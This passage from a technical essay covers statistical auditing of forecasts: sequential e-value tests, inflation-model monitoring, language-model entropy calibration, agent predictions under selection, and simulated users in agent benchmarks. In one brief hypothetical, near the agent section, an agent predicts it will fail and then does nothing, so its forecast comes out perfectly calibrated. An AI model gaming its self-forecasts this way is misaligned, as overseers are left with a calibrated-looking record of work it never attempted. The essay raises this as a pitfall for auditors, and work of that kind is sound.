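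Some outcomes can't recur. Each patient either survives five years or doesn't, and tomorrow's noon temperature occurs only once. In other cases repetition is possible. Doctors can label a scan many times, and engineers can repeat a wind-tunnel measurement, as Foglia and colleagues note of experimental science in general. For survival, an auditor could pair two patients with the same age and tumour size and treat that description as the input. If the model uses nothing else, the auditor can use such pairs to measure how far its predictions are from the survival rates of people who fit each description, but not how much two such patients' chances of survival differ.

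## Outcomes in sequence and agents that affect them

When an outcome can't recur, an auditor who wants more evidence has to wait for new inputs, whose outcomes arrive one at a time. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance, so rerunning the test after each outcome raises the chance of rejecting a correct model. For example, a standard test of an average at the 5% level, run at ten equally spaced points as the data arrive, rejects a correct model at least once about 19% of the time.

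*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who updates a model and plans to test it after a year. If the forecaster notices a strong bias after six months and tests then, an ordinary p-value is not valid, because the data influenced when the test stopped. If the forecaster waits for the full year, the bias may change direction in the second half and leave an almost flat PIT histogram.

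### Betting against a forecaster

Arnold and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet. Suppose a tester suspects that a model's temperature forecasts are too low, which would push the PIT values up. The tester starts with one euro and each day bets half of the current capital, at even odds, that the next PIT value will be above 0.5. A win increases the capital by half, and a loss halves it.

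If the model is calibrated, both results are equally likely, so the capital changes by a factor of (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 on average. PIT values of 0.92, 0.61, 0.34 and 0.77 would turn €1 into €1.50, then €2.25, €1.13 and €1.69. The capital at any time is an e-value. By Ville's inequality (1939), it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20 if the model is calibrated. The tester can therefore check the results every day and reject the model at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches €20.

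If 75% of PIT values are really above 0.5, the capital typically grows by about 14% a day and reaches €20 after about 23 days. If the forecasts are instead too high, so that 75% of PIT values are below 0.5, the capital typically shrinks by a third each day, and the test will almost certainly never reject. The bet affects the test's power but not its validity, as long as the tester chooses it before seeing the outcome.

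Arnold and colleagues let past PIT values determine the next bet. They fit a beta distribution to them, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 that includes slopes, humps and U-shapes. The capital is then multiplied by the height of the fitted curve at the next PIT value z:

E(z) = zᵃ⁻¹(1 − z)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b)

Here a and b are the fitted parameters, and B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1, so E(z) averages 1 when z is uniform. With a = 2 and b = 1, the curve is the line 2z, so a PIT value of 0.92 multiplies the capital by 1.84 and a value of 0.34 multiplies it by 0.68. In simulations, this test's power was competitive with that of established tests that need a fixed sample size.

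The sequential test misses the same faults as other PIT tests. Arnold and colleagues adapt the unfocused forecaster, which shifts its forecasts according to a coin toss, to a series of daily outcomes. Its PIT values are still uniform and independent, so no betting strategy that uses only those values can make money on average.

### Overlapping forecasts

Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation 12 months ahead and issues a new forecast every month. The March and April forecasts share 11 months, and a jump in oil prices during those months affects both outcomes. Even a perfect forecaster's PIT values are then dependent. The simple bet is also no longer valid, because the tester would have to place the April bet before learning the March result.

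Arnold and colleagues therefore split the forecasts into 12 series, one for each calendar month. Each series has its own capital and one bet a year, and the outcome of the previous forecast in the series is available before each bet. The overall e-value is the average capital of the 12 series.

Ville's inequality applies to each series but not to their average, so a tester who wants to be able to stop at any time needs a stricter rule. The tester averages the highest capital that each series has reached so far and rejects only if this average reaches e × ln(h)/α, where e is 2.718, h is the number of series and α is the significance level. At the 1% level, the threshold is 675 for forecasts 12 months ahead, compared with 100 for forecasts one month ahead.

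### Monitoring inflation forecasts

In August 2026, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel applied this test to nine inflation forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. They first fitted each model to the earliest 40% of a region's data. They then re-estimated it every month with the data available at the time and used it to forecast inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. This gave 470 one-month-ahead forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area, ending in April 2025.

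The table compares the e-values with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on the whole period for two of the models. The dynamic factor model summarises about 20 economic series with a few common trends, and the random forest averages many decision trees.

| One-month forecasts | Highest e-value (order of magnitude) | KS p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model, United States | 10,000 | 0.97 |
| Dynamic factor model, euro area | 10 million | 0.815 |
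| Random forest, United States | 100 trillion | Almost 0 |
| Random forest, euro area | 100 | 0.004 |

In the euro area, the e-value for the dynamic factor model stayed near 1 for most of the period and rose sharply from late 2022, when inflation was much more variable than the model predicted. The pooled PIT values didn't show this failure because they included the earlier years of good forecasts. In the United States, the same model's forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, so the errors partly cancelled when pooled.

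The American e-value fell in the early 2000s even though the forecasts were still wrong. The test's bets had adapted to forecasts that were too wide, so the e-value fell when the forecasts became too narrow. A falling e-value doesn't show that a model's forecasts have become correct. Nor would the fall have invalidated a rejection made in the 1990s, when the e-value passed 100.

The study covers 108 combinations of model, region and horizon, so a few moderately large e-values could be due to chance. An e-value of 10 million is still strong evidence after a Bonferroni correction, which divides it by 108. However, the KS test is a weak baseline because it has low power against forecasts that are too narrow. At longer horizons, Grob and colleagues found several cases where the KS test rejected and the e-values did not. The sequential test has less power at these horizons, with fewer than 15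 outcomes per series for 12-month forecasts in the euro area. But the KS test's p-values assume independence, and overlapping forecasts are not independent, so some of its rejections may be false.

### Many forecasts of one event

A forecaster may also update a prediction many times before its outcome is known. A model that forecasts Saturday's temperature every day from Monday to Friday makes five forecasts of a single thermometer reading. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) proposes a test for such sequences.

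Their test relies on the fact that a good forecaster can't expect to revise a forecast in a particular direction. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 40% chance of rain on Saturday, and Tuesday's will give either 60% or 30%. The chance that Tuesday's forecast will be 60% must then be one in three, because ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 30% = 40%. If that chance were higher, Monday's forecast should have been higher too. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

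Wilkinson and Ferro extend auto-calibration to sequences. Each forecast must be right given that forecast and all the earlier ones. To test this, they use each forecast to check the one before it:

1. Draw a random "synthetic" outcome from Tuesday's forecast.
2. Compute its PIT value under Monday's forecast.
3. Repeat for each later pair of days, and use the real outcome for Friday's forecast.

Suppose Monday's forecast is centred at 18 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a draw from Tuesday's forecast gives 20.2 °C. The draw's PIT value under Monday's forecast is about 0.86. If the sequence is auto-calibrated, all five PIT values are uniform and independent.

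One example is a forecaster who moves only halfway from the previous forecast to the one that the evidence supports. After warm news, the next revision also tends to be upwards, so the synthetic PIT values depend on the earlier revisions. Another forecaster centres every forecast correctly but thinks that each day's news has a standard deviation of 2 degrees when it is 1. This error can be detected from the synthetic PIT values, which fall too often in the middle of the range, but not by an older method that checks whether revisions of the central forecast average zero and are uncorrelated.

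The effect is small while the event is far away. With ten days of news remaining, the synthetic outcomes have 92.5% of the variance that the forecast implies, while the real outcome has only 25% of the variance that the last forecast implies. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the single real outcome.

Wilkinson and Ferro say their test mainly assesses whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. If a tester compared the forecasts for Saturday's temperature with a reading from another continent, only the last PIT value would change. A model that repeated the same forecast every day would have perfectly uniform synthetic PIT values, however poor that forecast was. The test can also miss inconsistencies. Wilkinson and Ferro construct three forecasts in which each neighbouring pair passes but the first and third do not match.

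A tester can reject forecasts before the event happens, because the test can work without the real outcome. If the forecasts don't form a martingale, they are not auto-calibrated, whatever the outcome. An auditor could therefore fault a model's monthly forecasts of an event in 2035 without waiting until then.

### When a model continues its own text

In normal use, a language model predicts each token from a history that includes its own earlier output, so it affects its later inputs in a way that a temperature forecast doesn't affect the weather. The tests of next-token distributions, including Rosenblatt's transform, instead use histories that people wrote.

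Small errors can accumulate in this setting. Suppose that at each token, a model has a 0.1% chance of writing something so odd that it never returns to normal text. This adds only about 0.001 per token to its log loss on human text. But when the model writes 1,000 tokens, it has a 63% chance of making such an error.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, were the first to measure such a drift by comparing a model's entropy on its own text with its log loss on human text. They report both as perplexities, roughly the number of plausible next words. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long texts. They also proved a limit on this gap, given the model's average divergence from the true distribution. However, for a divergence of 0.001 per token and texts of 1,000 tokens, the limit is higher than the largest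 possible entropy, so good one-step predictions guarantee almost nothing about long texts.

A model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy per token when it generates text equals its average log loss per token on human text. A perfect model has this property, because both quantities then equal the entropy of human text. The converse is false. A model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability is also entropy calibrated, although its text is gibberish.

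#### Larger models and longer texts

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang measured entropy calibration in 19 base models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples from each dataset. Each prompt contained the task description, if there was one, followed by 128 tokens of human text, and the model wrote up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers compared the model's entropy at each step with its log loss at the same position in the human version.

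Log loss stayed roughly constant or fell slightly over the course of a text, but entropy rose. For prose, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. The researchers fitted a power law in which the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power. An exponent of 0 means that the gap doesn't depend on model size.

| Model families | Exponent, prose | Gap left after a tenfold increase in size | Exponent, code | Gap left after a tenfold increase in size |
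|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | About 0 | 100% | About −0.2 | 63% |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | About −0.13 | 74% | About −0.35 | 45% |

In the newer families, halving the gap would take a model about 200 times as large for prose, but only about seven times as large for code.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words and ideas cause the difference. In their simplified theory, a model goes wrong when it generates something that appeared only once in its training data. Prose has so many rare items that more data always brings new ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/iᵅ, the chance of generating an item that appeared only once scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. They measured α as 0.918 for Wikipedia, 1.114 for stories and 1.5 for code, which gives predicted exponents of 0.089, −0.10 and −0.33.

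These predictions are close to the measured exponents, but three datasets are weak evidence for a general law. In addition, the theory is about the amount of data, while the experiment varied the number of parameters. The two need not grow together. For example, the Pythia models differ in size but all learned from the same amount of text.

Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy fell below log loss, though not in every model family. Lowering the sampling temperature had a similar effect. A post-trained model can therefore write long, coherent texts while assigning too little probability to much of what people write. Cao and colleagues prove that an adjustment could in theory calibrate entropy without raising log loss, but their procedure is too slow to use.

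Entropy calibration compares two averages, so it doesn't require people to continue the model's text and can't show whether any particular prediction was right. An auditor could test predictions made partway through the model's own text by paying people to continue it. This would test the predictions against those people's choices, with only one outcome per text unless several people continued each one.

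### Results of actions that an agent doesn't take

An agent's choices also determine which outcomes the auditor sees. Suppose an agent trying to repair a program predicts the chance that each of three commands will work. Its predictions influence which one it runs, and the results of the other two remain unknown.

This selection can make the visible outcomes unrepresentative. Suppose every command works half the time, but the agent assigns the three commands success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70% in an arbitrary order. Its average prediction, 50%, is correct. But if it always runs the command with the highest prediction, the auditor sees only commands with a 70% prediction, and these succeed 50% of the time.

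The auditor can still use these results to reject the agent's predictions. If every prediction were right, the commands the agent ran would succeed as often as predicted, because the agent chooses each command before it sees the result. But even if the results match the predictions for those commands, that does not show that the agent's other predictions are right.

If the agent chooses at random with known probabilities, the auditor can correct for the selection by weighting. The table shows an example with 1,000 tasks. In each task, the agent could run A, B or C.

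| Command | Predicted success | True success | Probability of running it | Runs | Successes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 70% | 700 | 560 | 1.43 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 20% | 200 | 80 | 5 |
| C | 40% | 20% | 10% | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Over the 1,000 runs, the average prediction is 72% and the success rate is 66%, so the agent looks overconfident by 6 percentage points. To estimate its overconfidence over all 3,000 predictions, the auditor weights each run by one divided by its probability of being chosen. A run of C, for example, stands for ten tasks in which the agent could have run C. The predictions exceed the actual number of successes by 0 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. The weighted excess is 0 + 200 + 200 = 400, and dividing by 3,000 gives 13.3 percentage points, which is the correct average of the overconfidence for A, B and C (0, 20 and 20 points).

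Here the auditor could have looked at the three commands separately. Weighting is more useful when every task offers different commands and the tasks therefore can't be grouped by command.

The estimate becomes less precise when the agent rarely takes one of the actions. In the example, the estimate's standard error is about 2 percentage points. If the agent ran C only 1% of the time and A 79% of the time, each run of C would have a weight of 100, and the standard error would be about 5 points.

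If the agent never runs C, weighting fails because the weight would be one divided by zero and there are no runs to apply it to. C might always fail or always work, so the agent's average error could be anywhere from 20 points of overconfidence to 13 points of underconfidence. More data from the same agent would not narrow this range. The auditor would have to make the agent try C occasionally, ideally in a test environment where a bad command can do no harm.

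Long tasks make the problem worse because each action affects the situations in which the agent later makes predictions. To estimate how the agent would do along a different path, the auditor has to multiply together the weights for every step. A sequence of ten choices that each had a probability of ½ has a weight of 1,024, so a few unusual runs can largely determine the estimate.

An agent that forecasts its own success can also influence the outcome. If it predicts a 0% chance of finishing a job and then does nothing, its forecast is perfectly calibrated. An audit of such forecasts should therefore also report how often the agent succeeds.

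### Simulated users

Many agents deal with people, whose replies are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have another language model play the user. They can then repeat a conversation as often as they like, but each reply is a draw from the second model, not from the people it imitates. Several studies in 2026 measured how much this substitution affects results.

Two of them used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent has to change a database correctly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first ran the benchmark's 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that simulated the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across the simulated users.

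They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes in five simulated runs, and gave them to people in four countries. The agent's success rate on these tasks was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with American participants. These averages are fairly close because larger differences in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of them. Ignoring direction, the gap averaged 15.1 percentage points over the six difficulty levels.

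Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. Task selection doesn't explain the differences between groups of people. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so one simulator can represent some users much better than others.

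In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out all 165 retail and airline tasks and compared them with 31 user simulators. The simulators were too polite and cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. On an index of similarity to human users, from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

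The results for task success were less clear. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the average gap in success rates. The gap was 8.1 percentage points between groups of people, and it ranged from 9.6 to 22.0 points between people and the simulators in the main table. The best simulators were thus almost as close to people as groups of people were to each other. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simulated users generally make the tasks too easy and inflate agents' success rates.

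Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, studied ordinary requests for help with coding and writing. They took 5,000 real conversations for each task from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. They used a language model to describe how each user behaved, then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They compared how real and simulated users were distributed across the clusters using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

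| Comparison with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed at random | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |

On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced the terse messages and blunt orders that real users write, and it added greetings and thanks that they usually leave out. Mixing two simulators helped only a little. Some of the measured gap may arise because the real users had talked to older assistants than the simulated users did, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The comparison between real users doesn't include this difference.

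A simulator that sounds more human doesn't necessarily give more accurate results. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, October 2026) compared simulators with 483 conversations between people and an agent based on GPT-5.2, which succeeded in 61% of them. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the user without a persona, the agent's success rate was 21 percentage points away from the human figure. With PPol, a method that writes realistic personas, the simulator scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour, but the error rose to 34 points. That measure favours PPol, because PPol's developers optimised the personas for the same features. The paper's own method reduced the error to 12 points with Gemini, but with Llama 3.1 8B every persona method did worse than using no persona.

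Kantharuban and Mueller also tried to replay individual users. Their method turns a completed human conversation into instructions about that person's behaviour, and a simulator then attempts the same task. They scored how well the simulator's successes and failures matched the users', with 1 being a perfect match. The best score was 0.62, while a simulator with the correct success rate but outcomes unrelated to the users' would score about 0.50. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because even the same person might not get the same result twice. But their results give little reason to treat a replay as a second outcome from the same user.

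### Rerunning an agent from a saved state

An auditor can save an agent's conversation, files and other data at some point and restart the agent from there many times. With 100 reruns, the auditor can estimate to within about 10 percentage points how often the agent asks the user a question before deleting a file.

These reruns measure the agent's distribution of actions, not how the outside world would respond. Suppose an agent predicts a 70% probability that a customer will accept a refund, and the customer refuses. The auditor still has only one answer from that customer, however many times they rerun the agent.

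The recorded answer is also valid only if the agent makes the same offer again. If it offers a voucher instead in a rerun, the auditor doesn't know how the customer would have answered, and has to use a simulated customer or ask another real one.

Reruns can provide new outcomes when the saved state includes everything that affects the result. If the agent is working on a copy of a program, the auditor can restore the copy and run all three commands from the earlier example, including the ones the agent would never choose. If the results vary by chance, running each command twice gives the paired outcomes that single-draw data lack. But the two runs must be independent. If the test environment stores the first result and returns it again, or restarts its random numbers from the same seed, the results will always agree, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that chance has no effect.
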